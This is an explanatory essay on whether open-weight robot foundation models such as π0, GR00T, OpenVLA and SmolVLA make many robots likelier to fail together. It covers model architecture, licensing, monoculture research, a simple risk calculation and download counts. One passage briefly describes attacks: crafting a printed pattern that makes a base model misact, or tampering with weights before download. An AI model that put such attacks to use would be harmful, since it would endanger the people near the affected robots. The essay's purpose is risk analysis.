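# Do open-weight robot foundation models increase or reduce correlated physical risk?

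## What are open-weight robot models, and what is correlated physical risk?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on data from many robots or many tasks so that others can adapt it to new ones. A common kind, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to a model called RT-2. Before RT-2, researchers had mostly trained a separate control program for each robot, task and environment.

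Some developers let anyone download such a model's trained parameters, called weights, which makes it an open-weight model. A robot maker can take the published version (the base model), train it further on recordings from its own machines (fine-tuning) and sell robots that run the result (a derivative). Physical Intelligence (2025), the company behind a model called π0, found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to fine-tune it for a variety of tasks, compared with about 10,000 hours to train π0 itself. So two companies that have never dealt with each other may sell robots built on the same base model, with whatever flaws it had. Those shared flaws are a reason to expect the robots to fail together, although each company may make this less likely by testing and changing its copy.

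### From a camera image to a movement

SmolVLA is a small open model from the AI company Hugging Face and several academic partners. It is a convenient example because Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of it in *SmolVLA*. Suppose the model controls a robot arm beside a dish rack and is told to "put the glass in the rack".

First, a network called the vision encoder converts the camera image into tokens, which are lists of numbers. SmolVLA uses at most 64 tokens per image. The words of the instruction also become tokens, and the readings from the robot's own body become one more. A language model takes all of these as a single sequence and combines them, so the word "glass" affects how much weight the network gives to the part of the image that shows the glass. A chatbot would turn the result into words, but SmolVLA stops halfway through the language model's layers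 to save time and passes on the intermediate numbers, called features.

The vision encoder and the language model together form the backbone, which robot developers usually take from an earlier vision-language model. SmolVLA's backbone comes from SmolVLM-2. π0's comes from Google's PaliGemma, according to Intel's *General-purpose robot foundation model (Pi0)*. A robot can therefore inherit components from a model that predates the robot model its maker downloaded.

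The features then go to the action head (Shukor and colleagues call it the action expert), which produces the movement. SmolVLA's action head uses flow matching. During training, the developers mix each recorded movement with random noise and train the head to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. In use, the head starts from noise and turns it into a movement step by step. The output is a chunk, a series of low-level motor commands for the next moments.

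In many systems the robot carries out the whole chunk before the model gets another image. If the features place the glass four centimeters too far to the left, the arm keeps heading for the wrong spot until the chunk ends. If the vision encoder produces nearly the same tokens for a clear glass as for the bare table behind it, even good later stages have very little information for locating the glass.

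Kadam and Parsa write the whole process as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over chunks of movements A, given an observation o made up of the images, the instruction and the robot's own state at time t. Most VLAs use only the current observation, so an arm that has just missed one glass approaches the next with no record of the miss, and nothing in the model itself keeps it from repeating the mistake indefinitely.

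Other open models differ from SmolVLA mostly at the last stage. OpenVLA produces movements as discrete tokens, through the same output layer that a language model uses for words. The π0 action head also uses flow matching, but it is part of the same transformer as the backbone and has access to the backbone's tokens at every layer. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 pairs a slow vision-language model with a separate fast action module, trained jointly.

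### The four families

Physical Intelligence published the code and weights of π0 in February 2025, in a repository called *openpi*, and added an improved version, π0.5, that September. The repository also includes a variant, π0-FAST. According to the README, the base models for all three were trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Part of the π0 data is Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of recordings from 21 institutions. The rest comes from seven of the company's own robot platforms, and the release does not include those recordings.

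π0.5 comes with two sets of license terms. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use. But the model's PaliGemma backbone is subject to Google's conditions, and LeRobot's *pi052 base*, a page from Hugging Face's robotics project, gives the Gemma license for π0.5. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* count sharing "Model Derivatives" with a third party as distribution. A company that sells robots running a retrained π0.5 therefore seems to be distributing the model under Google's terms, even if it has never had contact with Google.

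NVIDIA released the first GR00T model, N1, in March 2025, with 2.19 billion parameters. The current downloadable version is N1.7, which NVIDIA says has 3 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 32,000 hours of real and 8,000 hours of simulated recordings. The weights are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the code is on GitHub. It is unclear which license applies, because NVIDIA's developer page lists Apache 2.0 while the model card lists the NVIDIA Open Model License. One user, hrayo712, asked the company to explain the mismatch in *License not Apache 2.0 ?*.

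*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, introduced a successor, GR00T 2, on November 9, 2026. GR00T 2 is a world action model, which predicts future camera images along with the movements, and is closely related to the VLAs described above. NVIDIA has already published 100,000 hours of human video from the training data. It planned to release the weights, code and adaptation recipes in December, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in mid-November that the weights had no license yet. NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models on December 1, but as of December 5 there were no reports that the weights had been released.

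Kim and colleagues released OpenVLA, an older and larger model with 7 billion parameters, in 2024. They trained it on 970,000 episodes (single recorded attempts at a task) from Open X-Embodiment. Its weights and training data are public. π0 was also trained partly on Open X-Embodiment, so a gap in those recordings could affect both models even though neither was built from the other.

SmolVLA, released in June 2025, is the most open of the four. Its developers published the code, weights and training data, which consist of about 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets that individual users had uploaded to Hugging Face. Shukor and colleagues report results comparable to those of models ten times its size. It can be trained on a single graphics processor and run on a consumer one, so people who can't afford to run the larger models can use it.

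### Who holds the weights

These four families are at the open end of a scale of access. A maker that downloads them can examine the parameters, run as many tests as it likes, retrain any part and keep the file indefinitely. Public training data also let a maker check what the model learned from. For example, the maker of a SmolVLA derivative can look up whether the recordings contain any transparent objects. With π0, this is possible only for the public portion of the data.

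Some models fall between open and closed, with weights that run on the robot under an agreement with the developer. Google DeepMind (2026) offers one, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, to early-access partners. It runs locally and adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data, so it may look much like an open model in daily use, but Google decides who gets it and on what conditions.

Hosted models, at the opposite end from open-weight ones, run on the developer's servers, and their weights stay private. The customer sends images and text over a network and gets an answer back. Gemini Robotics ER 2, available through Google AI Studio, works this way, but it handles only planning and conversation, and other models produce the motor commands. Some designs are mixed, such as the first Gemini Robotics model, which ran its backbone in the cloud and the part that produces movements on the robot.

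This scale does not describe where the computing happens. An open-weight model can also run on a remote server, and SmolVLA's software supports that. If the robot maker owns the server, a failure stops only that maker's robots, but if a developer's server fails, every customer that depends on it is affected at the same time.

### When failures coincide

Suppose four companies make kitchen robots with different arms and cameras, but all fine-tuned the same base model. A drinks brand introduces a thin, perfectly clear tumbler, and within a week it is in thousands of kitchens. The base model's training data contained almost nothing like it, and none of the companies added examples during fine-tuning. Robots of all four brands misjudge the position of the tumbler's rim by a few centimeters. Some miss the tumbler, and others knock it to the floor.

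Failures are correlated when several robots fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. This is a different problem from a high failure rate. If 100 robots each fail on 1% of days and the failures are independent, the group averages one failure a day, and the chance that ten or more robots fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the failures instead come from a shared flaw that is triggered in every robot at once on 1% of days, each robot's failure rate and the group's average stay the same, but all 100 robots fail on the same day, typically after months without any failures.

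By comparison, 100 robots that each fail independently on one day in ten have ten times as many failures. But the number of failures is fairly steady, usually between seven and thirteen a day, so a company can plan its repair staff and spare machines around it. A company can't cover all 100 robots failing at once in the same way, because nobody keeps 100 spares.

Almost any system that relies on cameras has trouble with clear glass, so robots with unrelated models might also have failed on the tumbler that week. Only the failures beyond those expected from unrelated models can be attributed to the shared base model. A laboratory can show that two models fail on the same test image, but whether two robots fail in the same week also depends on when each encounters such an object. If the tumbler had reached one city in March and another in October, the same flaw would have caused two minor local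 problems, with time to fix the robots in between.

A failed task also doesn't always cause physical harm, meaning injury to a person or damage to property. A gripper that misjudges an object's position can close on air and hurt nobody, or it can send broken glass across a floor where a child is walking. The outcome often depends on factors outside the model, such as limits on force and speed, an emergency stop, and how close people are standing. Published scores rarely show whether failures caused harm, because they count completed tasks. Docca reports that GR00T 2 averaged 95% success across 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each. About one attempt in twenty failed, but a dropped cable and a crushed finger would count the same in that figure. Correlated physical risk is the risk that many robots cause harm together, and it depends on how likely their failures are to coincide and how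 much damage each one does.

Failures can coincide for three reasons. The first is ordinary error, as in the tumbler example, where a flaw nobody intended appears when the world changes in the same way for many robots. Standard tests may miss such flaws. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Four makers could therefore run the same benchmark, get excellent results and ship the same flaw.

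An attacker can choose when to make many robots fail, whereas ordinary errors need a trigger that happens to reach many robots at once. The attacker might search for a printed pattern that makes the base model produce a wrong movement, then put it where many robots running derivatives of the model will encounter it. Or the attacker might tamper with the weights before robot makers download them.

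The remaining cause is a faulty update or an outage. A company releases a defective version or a server goes down, and the robots that depend on it stop working. This can do damage even if no robot hits anyone. If all the delivery robots in a hospital halt, for example, medicines arrive late. A model's place on the scale of access directly affects this cause. The developer of a hosted model can improve or break it for every customer in one step. A downloaded file stays the same, including any known flaws, until the robot maker replaces it.

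## How could open weights raise or lower the risk that many robots fail together?

Whether open weights make robots more likely to fail together depends on how often robot makers pass on a base model's flaws and how often they remove them. Hardly anyone has examined this question for robots. Most of the published reasoning concerns language models, hiring software and image classifiers, and only some of it applies to robots.

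### The case that open weights raise the risk

A robot maker that can download a capable model for free has little reason to train its own, so if one free model is clearly the best, most makers may end up using it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI agents in general. Only well-resourced developers can afford to train leading foundation models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar ones and share their failure modes, security holes and biases. But this argument rests on the cost of training, and a closed model far ahead of its rivals would concentrate the market too. It is unclear whether free weights make the concentration worse. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that open release probably increases competition among companies that build applications, but that its effect on concentration among developers of base models is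 uncertain. For robots, open release could therefore lead to many more brands without increasing the number of base models they run on.

The next premise is that derivatives keep the original model's flaws. This is plausible because a maker fine-tunes on a few hours of its own tasks, and recordings of folding towels do little to correct a mistake about clear glass. Failure-First's *Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Assessment for Shared VLM Backbones* makes the claim most bluntly: a weakness in a backbone reaches every robot that uses it, whatever the robot's body, so companies should use several backbones where safety is critical. Failure-First is a small project, and its brief is only a statement of position. By its own account, nobody has tested the claim across many robot bodies on one backbone. Its main example is Gemini Robotics, whose weights Google does not publish, so its argument applies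 to any shared backbone, open or closed.

At the third step, an attacker who has the weights can try millions of altered images on a private computer and use the model's internal numbers to improve each attempt. The developer of a hosted model can watch for this and block the account. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to monitor use among five properties that set open models apart. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, says that robot developers have strong reasons to run models on the robot itself, to avoid delays and dropped connections, and that this will probably make the models harder to secure. Closed models that run on the robot have the same problem.

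Finally, a developer can stop new downloads of published weights, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it cannot revoke the copies that people already have, and users can pass those copies on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that open-weight models are hard for any single developer to control. If Physical Intelligence found a dangerous flaw in π0, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but it might not know whom to warn and could not make anyone install the correction.

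The first two premises matter most. If makers choose many different base models, or if retraining removes most flaws, few robots will share a given flaw, even if an attacker can easily study the weights.

### The case that they lower it

Kapoor and colleagues are also the main source for the argument that open weights lower the risk. They accept that foundation models lead to monoculture, in which many applications depend on the same model. As a warning, they cite Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put huge numbers of computers at risk because so many used Intel or ARM-based processors. But they argue that open models are easier to customize, so applications built on them may behave more differently from one another, which would make shared failures less severe. They expect this effect but cite no measurement of it.

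When weights are open, a robot's maker, its competitors, auditors and university laboratories can all inspect them. One of them may find the problem with clear tumblers before it reaches a kitchen. Kapoor and colleagues caution that access to weights makes scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone does it, and that some questions also require the training data.

The maker can also retrain the model in ways that its competitors don't. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning too, but their services limit what customers can change, so open weights give makers more freedom. Makers may not use that freedom in ways that prevent shared failures, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied how AI assistance affects the programs that people write for Kaggle's data-science contests. The choices people made themselves stayed diverse, while those they left to the AI model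 converged on common defaults. If robot makers behave similarly, their products will differ in the tasks they advertise but stay alike in whatever nobody thought to change. Even extensive customization could therefore leave the same unnoticed flaws in many robots.

A robot maker that dislikes one open base model can test others on its own robot and switch without asking anyone's permission. This produces variety only if makers choose different models, and they may all choose the same one if they rely on the same benchmark.

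A model that runs on the robot keeps running when a distant data center fails, even if the maker has never inspected or changed it. The rest of the argument that open weights lower the risk depends on makers inspecting or changing the model. So the two sides disagree less about what open weights permit than about what a company with a product to ship will do with them.

### Putting both arguments into one calculation

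The earlier example of 100 robots, each failing 1% of the time, also gives the two extremes for 100 makers. If their models fail independently, ten or more fail together about 8 times in 100 million, and if the models are identical, all 100 fail together 1% of the time.

Real derivatives fall somewhere in between, and three quantities help to place them. The base share, s, is the fraction of robots that use a particular base model. The inheritance rate, r, is the chance that a derivative keeps a given flaw of that base, and q is the chance that the base has the flaw to begin with. Now draw two robots at random from different makers. The chance that both use the base is s × s. If the base has the flaw, the chance that both derivatives kept it is r × r. The chance that both robots fail through this one inherited flaw, when they meet the condition that triggers it, is therefore

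q · s² · r²

A flaw that stays in use for two years has more chances to do damage than one that a developer fixes in a week. Multiplying q · s² · r² by T, the time the flaw stays in use, gives a rough measure of total exposure.

Since both s and r are squared, only their product matters. That product is the fraction of all robots that carry the flaw, given that the base has it. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured:

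| Case | s | r | Robots with the flaw (s · r) | Chance that a pair shares it (s² · r²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular open base, substantial retraining | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Less popular hosted model, no changes | 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Popular open base, light retraining | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% | 0.29 |
| Equally popular hosted model, no changes | 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 0.36 |

The first two rows show the break-even point. An open base with twice the hosted model's market share is no worse than the hosted model if retraining removes half of the base's flaws. If q is 0.1, both give a 0.9% chance that the pair fails together. At equal shares, the open base is better if retraining removes any flaws.

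Slower fixes can reverse this. Suppose the hosted developer fixes the flaw in one month and the open derivatives keep it for four. The open base then has four times the exposure in the break-even case, and its inheritance rate would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 to offset that.

The calculation makes two assumptions that lower its results. It counts only one dominant base, although other shared models have flaws too. Three hosted models with 30% of the market each would give roughly 0.27 in the last column instead of 0.09, while adding two smaller open bases with 20% each to the first row would raise that row's result only to 0.11. The calculation also assumes that each maker's model inherits a flaw independently of the others. If makers all follow the same published fine-tuning recipe, they may keep or lose a flaw together. If they always do, r² becomes r, and the first row's result doubles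 to 0.18.

The assumption of equal q could be wrong in either direction. More outsiders can test an open base model before robots use it. But Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and logs that closed developers use to improve their own.

### When a better model gives a worse result

An unusual condition can trigger a flaw that many robots share. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

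In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a shared algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking, errors included. They proved that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both adopt it, the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had kept their evaluators.

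The harm comes from the second hire. If both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the runner-up from a ranking whose errors have already affected the first choice. If it used its own evaluators, it would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better, on average, than the runner-up in that ranking. Second, the firm that chooses second must be better off when the firm that chooses first uses a less accurate ranking.

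Robots mostly don't compete with each other the way hiring firms do. A firm that hires a candidate makes that person unavailable to other firms, but a robot that picks up a glass in one kitchen doesn't make the task harder for a robot across town. When each robot works alone, a more accurate shared model reduces failures under normal conditions, and sharing does harm only when a common flaw causes trouble in many places at once.

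The result does carry over to robots that back each other up. For example, a second warehouse robot might retry every item the first one drops. If the two use unrelated models that each fail independently on 10% of items, both fail on 1%. If they share a better model that fails on only 5% of items, but always the same ones, both fail on 5%. The shared model therefore leaves five times as many items on the floor, even though each robot fails half as often.

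A robot maker gets the full benefit of a more reliable base model, but much of the harm from a simultaneous failure falls on hospitals, repair services and other makers' customers. Every maker can therefore have a good reason to choose the same model, even though they would be safer as a group if they didn't all use it.

### What happens when systems share only some parts

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled firms that share an entire algorithm, but robot makers typically share a base model and then modify it. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues ran the first tests of this looser kind of sharing in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Their component-sharing hypothesis is that when systems share training data or a foundation model, more people get a bad result from every one of them.

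They needed a measure that would not simply rise because the systems were inaccurate. Their homogenization ratio, H, divides the observed rate at which all systems fail on the same case by the product of their separate failure rates:

H = P(all systems fail on the same case) / (failure rate of system 1 × … × failure rate of system k)

If the systems fail independently, H is 1. Bommasani and colleagues give an example with four people and two classifiers that are both wrong about the same two people. Each classifier fails half the time, so if their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail for 25% of people. Both fail for 50%, which is twice that rate, so H is 2.

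H can be hard to compare between settings. Two identical systems have an H of 2 if they fail half the time, but an H of 100 if they fail 1% of the time. H also doesn't measure how far a flaw has spread. In the q · s² · r² calculation, each robot fails with probability q · s · r, so H for a pair is 1/q regardless of s and r. Halving the inheritance rate would therefore prevent three quarters of the joint failures without changing H, which would fall only if the robots also had unrelated failures. Reports of H for robots should therefore include the joint failure rate.

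**Shared data.** Bommasani and colleagues used records of 1,000 German credit contracts, US Census data on 3.6 million people and records of 21,790 law students. For each dataset, they trained models for two or three predictions, such as whether a person had a job and whether the same person had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. They tested both setups with four types of model and averaged 25 runs for each setting.

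Models that shared a sample generally had a higher H than models with separate samples, although their error rates were almost identical. There were exceptions, partly because cases on which every model fails are rare and their number varies between runs. The effect was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1. For robots, the equivalent would be every model mishandling a particular kind of kitchenware while their average performance on kitchenware looks respectable.

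**Shared models.** The other experiments adapted a foundation model in several ways. The team used CLIP to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace, and RoBERTa for four text classification tasks, including movie reviews and hate speech. Linear probing leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its features, BitFit changes a small set of parameters called biases, and full fine-tuning changes all the parameters. The team also trained image models from scratch with CLIP's architecture. They ran each method with five random seeds.

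| Method | Foundation-model parameters left unchanged | Homogenization, images | Homogenization, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 100% | Middle | Highest |
| BitFit | 99.92% | Not tested | Lower, about equal to fine-tuning |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | Lowest | Lower, about equal to BitFit |
| Training from scratch | No foundation model | Highest | Not tested |

Under the hypothesis, H should rise with the amount of sharing. It did when the team compared probing with fine-tuning, for both images and text. But the image models trained from scratch, which shared no foundation model, had the highest H. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs that were their only training data, while CLIP's much broader training kept its derivatives from doing the same. The BitFit result also fits the hypothesis poorly, since BitFit left 99.92%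 of the parameters unchanged and still gave about the same H as changing all of them. The number of changed parameters is evidently a poor measure of how different a derivative has become.

The paper plots H on graphs, and its one table of results shows how the measures relate to each other across 45 image systems and 15 text systems. The version of H that averages over groups had almost no linear relation to the joint failure rate expected from the models' errors (R² was 0.00 for images and 0.06 for text, with rank correlations of 0.09 and −0.22). So accuracy scores are a poor predictor of homogenization. The version based on the worst-off group had an almost perfect linear relation to a standard measure of unfairness for images (R² of 1.0), but only a weak one for text (0.13).

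For robot makers, the results suggest that sharing a base model is not necessarily worse than training separately, and that deeper retraining probably helps. I would not draw stronger conclusions from them, because finding a necklace in a photograph is very different from controlling a robot arm.

### What later work changed

H compares how often systems fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the result depends on that baseline. Suppose one scene in ten contains clear glass, and two unrelated robot models each fail on half of the glass scenes and never elsewhere. Each fails on 5% of scenes overall, so independence predicts joint failure on 0.25%. They actually fail together on 2.5%, so H is 10, even though the models share only a difficulty with glass.

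Jo and colleagues reanalyzed two collections of language-model results, one with 72 models answering 14,042 questions and another with 451 models answering 11,994. Once they accounted for differences in question difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

The team also found that comparing only closely related models can hide correlation. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation shrank to noise, because the analysis attributed the errors they all shared to difficulty. The correlation reappeared as the team added models from other companies. In the larger collection, models clustered by contributor, family or development process, which the team took as evidence of some real monoculture. Researchers who test derivatives of a robot model therefore also need to run unrelated models on the same scenes.

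In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied mathematically when retraining can keep yes-or-no classifiers from all failing on the same cases. They separated two sources of error. Some errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random starting point, so training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors come from the data. If the shared sample contains no example of a rare case, all the models may fail on it, however many times they are retrained.

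More independent data makes it less likely that a rare case is missed. If a case makes up one in a thousand examples, a sample of 1,000 misses it about 37% of the time, while a sample of 5,000 misses it about 0.7% of the time. A maker that fine-tunes a downloaded base model again on the same public recordings may therefore not improve how its robots handle the tumbler. Recordings from its own customers' kitchens might help, if some of those kitchens have such a tumbler.

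In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, partly because the number of jobs is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. This reason does not apply to robots, because the number of accidents, such as broken glasses, is not fixed.

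Other parts of Hedden and Raghavan's argument do extend to robots. They suggest that one shared algorithm can make discrimination and other problems easier to detect, because the results trace back to a single source. Similarly, when a flaw is found in one robot model, every maker that built on the same base model can look for it in their own. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that several different algorithms can together make better decisions than one algorithm of equal quality, but point out that a single system could combine them and do at least as well. A robot maker could try this by running several unrelated models and stopping the arm when they disagree, though this takes extra computing power and the robot may have little to spare.

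### Open weights compared with what?

If a laboratory stopped publishing its weights, the robot makers that rely on them would have to use something else. The effect on correlated risk would depend on what they chose.

Some would use a hosted model. Unless its developer offers fine-tuning, every customer gets the same flaws and r is close to 1. Customers also depend on the same server, but one fix reaches them all, which may make T much shorter. A closed model licensed to run on the robot doesn't need the server, but customers still rely on the developer for deeper changes.

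Other makers would train their own models, so they couldn't inherit the same flaw from a common base. Their robots could still fail together, because the makers might use the same public recordings, or backbones from the same supplier. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three language models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so a surprising event pushes all their errors in the same direction. Even so, having separate developers clearly does not guarantee that models will make independent mistakes.

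In-house models may also fail more often than models built on an open base. A small maker that can collect 20 hours of recordings cannot match a base trained on 10,000 hours. Suppose its own model would fail on 3% of conditions, and a derivative of the open base on 1%. Two makers with independent in-house models would fail together on 0.09% of conditions. Two makers with identical derivatives would fail together on 1%, about eleven times as often, although each would have only a third as many failures. The shared base is the better choice if the harm from each failure simply adds up, but the worse one if simultaneous failures do enough extra damage, for example by overwhelming the staff who would normally step in.

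In reality, without open weights, some makers would buy a hosted model and others would build their own. An open base with a 60% share and an inheritance rate of 0.5 gives 0.09 in the pair calculation. If its weights had never been available, and half of the robot makers using it had bought the same hosted model while the rest built independent ones, the hosted model would have a 30% share and the result would also be 0.09. If two thirds had bought the hosted model, the result would be 0.16 and open weights would be safer, but if one in six had, it would be 0.01 and open weights would be riskier.

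## How many robots are built on the same few open models?

The comparison between open and hosted models depends on the fraction of robots in use that are built on the same base model, called the base share, s. The closest available evidence is indirect and comes from Hugging Face's counts of downloads and uploaded derivatives, and from developers who name some of the companies that use their models. This evidence suggests a lot of experimenting with a few open base models, little documented commercial use so far, and a growing choice of alternatives.

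### Derivatives and downloads

A model's page on Hugging Face shows its downloads over the past month. The page's "model tree" counts the derivatives whose uploaders named that model as their base.

| Base model | Date of count | Fine-tuned derivatives | Downloads in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | August 2026 | 328 | 21,342 |
| π0 | August 2026 | 49 | 26,860 |
| SmolVLA | September 2025 | 631 | 25,344 |

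The first two rows come from *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* and *π₀ (Pi0) (LeRobot)*, Hugging Face's official pages for the versions its LeRobot library distributes. The third row comes from the page where Shukor and colleagues published SmolVLA, and its data is too old to use for ranking SmolVLA against the other two models.

The counts can grow quickly. GR00T N1.7 had 22 fine-tuned derivatives in early June 2026, according to wsagi's *GR00T-N1.7 · RoboCasa OpenCabinet (MimicGen two-stage)*, and 71 in July, according to robocurve's *GR00T N1.7*. Its predecessor, N1.6, had about 34,000 downloads a month in April, according to Mixpeek's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, a software vendor's copy of Hugging Face data. A mirror of the π0.5 page, Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, stored in January 2026, showed one fine-tuned derivative and 1,725 downloads.

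OpenVLA had far more downloads. In June 2025, the OpenVLA team's page listed 318,000 for the main model, but only between 234 and about 5,200 for each of four versions the team had fine-tuned. Some downloads may be automated. A test script that fetches the model can add a download every time it runs, and Hugging Face (2026), in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, warns that automated systems inflate the counts of smaller models.

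Download and derivative counts can also give very different shares for the same models. In August, π0 had more downloads than π0.5 but less than a sixth as many derivatives. If these were the only two base models, π0.5's share would be 87% by derivatives and 44% by downloads. The pair calculation squares s, so π0.5's term would be 0.76 by derivatives and 0.20 by downloads. Neither count includes makers that take the weights directly from Physical Intelligence's repository.

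Hugging Face found that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. But these figures cover all models on the site, including chatbots and image generators, not just those for robots. They also don't show that any single model dominates, since the top 200 averaged only about 0.25% of downloads each.

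The same analysis found that people's engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. A robot can stay in service for years, so a model that hardly anyone downloads anymore could still be running on many machines. Download counts measure new interest, so they can miss the older installations that s also depends on.

Robotics datasets on Hugging Face rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, which made robotics the largest dataset category on the site. Text generation was second, with about 5,000. Much of the activity comes from people with cheap equipment. In *LeRobot*, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) counted more than 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot library's format by September 2025, from about 2,200 contributors. Over half came from the SO-100 and SO-101, simple arms that cost around €225. Those datasets averaged about 15 episodes each, compared with roughly 1,600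 for datasets from the Panda, a much more expensive arm common in research. The growth in datasets therefore shows that many more people are trying robot learning, but it is weak evidence about commercial robots.

### What a repository stands for

Some derivatives are plainly exercises. The user m3 labels one "Smoke-test only" in *GR00T N1.7* because it was trained for only 100 steps on five recordings. In *smolvla base libero*, araycn trained SmolVLA for 500 steps on simulated data and reported no evaluation. The user pravsels published *groot1.7_block_stack_20k*, a block-stacking model with two downloads, and links to an earlier repository for the same task, so one small project can add two derivatives to the count.

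One team can also add to several models' counts. A two-member group, nttdb-robofm, published five models for picking up Lego, based on GR00T N1.7, π0.5, SmolVLA, π0 and a smaller model called ACT. None had more than nine downloads. The group was probably comparing its options, but someone counting repositories could mistake this for five robot projects that had each chosen a different model.

The counts miss other derivatives. yrrhall's *smolvla base* is a re-upload of SmolVLA that doesn't declare its source, so anything built on it may not appear in the official tree. Tensor Auto's *pi05_base* is a copy of LeRobot's copy of π0.5, "with the missing language embeddings fixed". Language embeddings are the numbers that represent the words of an instruction inside the model. The description implies that LeRobot's version lacked them. If so, everyone who started from that version got the same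 defect, whatever robot they had.

Even for language models, the number of derivatives depends heavily on how "derivative" is defined. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, but over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. For robots, the biggest gap in public counts is probably private derivatives. A company that sells kitchen robots, for example, has little reason to upload its retrained model for competitors to copy. Public counts are therefore most likely to miss the models in commercial robots, which are also the robots most likely to work near people.

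Model trees also leave out robots that don't share a base model. ACT had the most uploads of any model type in LeRobot, according to Cadene and colleagues. It has only 52 million parameters and can learn a single task from about 50 recordings, without starting from a robot foundation model. Two robots that run ACT therefore use the same model design but inherit nothing from a shared robot model. ACT is also faster than π0, taking 5 milliseconds to produce a chunk of movements on a high-end graphics card, compared with 209 for π0. On a 2021 laptop, π0 never finished within the five-second limit. So even if every SmolVLA or π0 derivative declared its base, each model's share of the derivatives would be larger than its share of all robots that learned from recordings.

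### Tests, deployments and in-house models

Docca names four companies that work with GR00T 2. Nexuni is testing it for handling laundry, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses. Foxconn is applying it to automation in server manufacturing, and MicroAGI uses a retrained version to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm. Foxconn's project sounds the closest to routine production, but the announcement doesn't give the number of robots for any of the four companies or report that any had moved from testing to regular service.

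All four companies are also partners who had GR00T 2 before its weights were public, so their choice doesn't show what companies do when anyone can download a model for free.

Licensing may have kept commercial use of the earlier GR00T models low. OpenRAL's *rskill gr00t n17 libero*, a page from a robot software project, lists N1, N1.5 and N1.6 as noncommercial and N1.7 as licensed for commercial use. NVIDIA (2026) promoted the commercial license when it released N1.7 in April, and described the model as ready for production work in material handling, packaging and inspection. If OpenRAL is right, the 34,000 monthly downloads of N1.6 could not have led to commercial robots without a separate agreement, and most commercial derivatives in the N1 line must be less than eight months old.

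Some large makers develop their own models. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, has UnifoLM-VLA-0, and Xiaomi has Xiaomi-Robotics-0. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a proposal for a common way to test and deploy robot models, cites a successor to Xiaomi's model with over 100,000 hours of training data and a humanoid project from XPENG Robotics and Tsinghua University. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) quotes an investor's estimate that about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data exist worldwide. The two figures may cover different kinds of recordings, but a company that can collect data on this scale needs someone else's base model less than a small maker with 20 hours does. Kadam and Parsa also note that most industrial models are trained mainly on their developers' own data.

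Other companies buy from a specialist such as Skild AI, which sells one model meant for many kinds of robot. Jayaraj describes plans to run it on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, and also describes Skild's work with the robot makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots. Foxconn is therefore linked to both Skild and GR00T 2, but a list of customers doesn't show how many of Foxconn's robots run either model.

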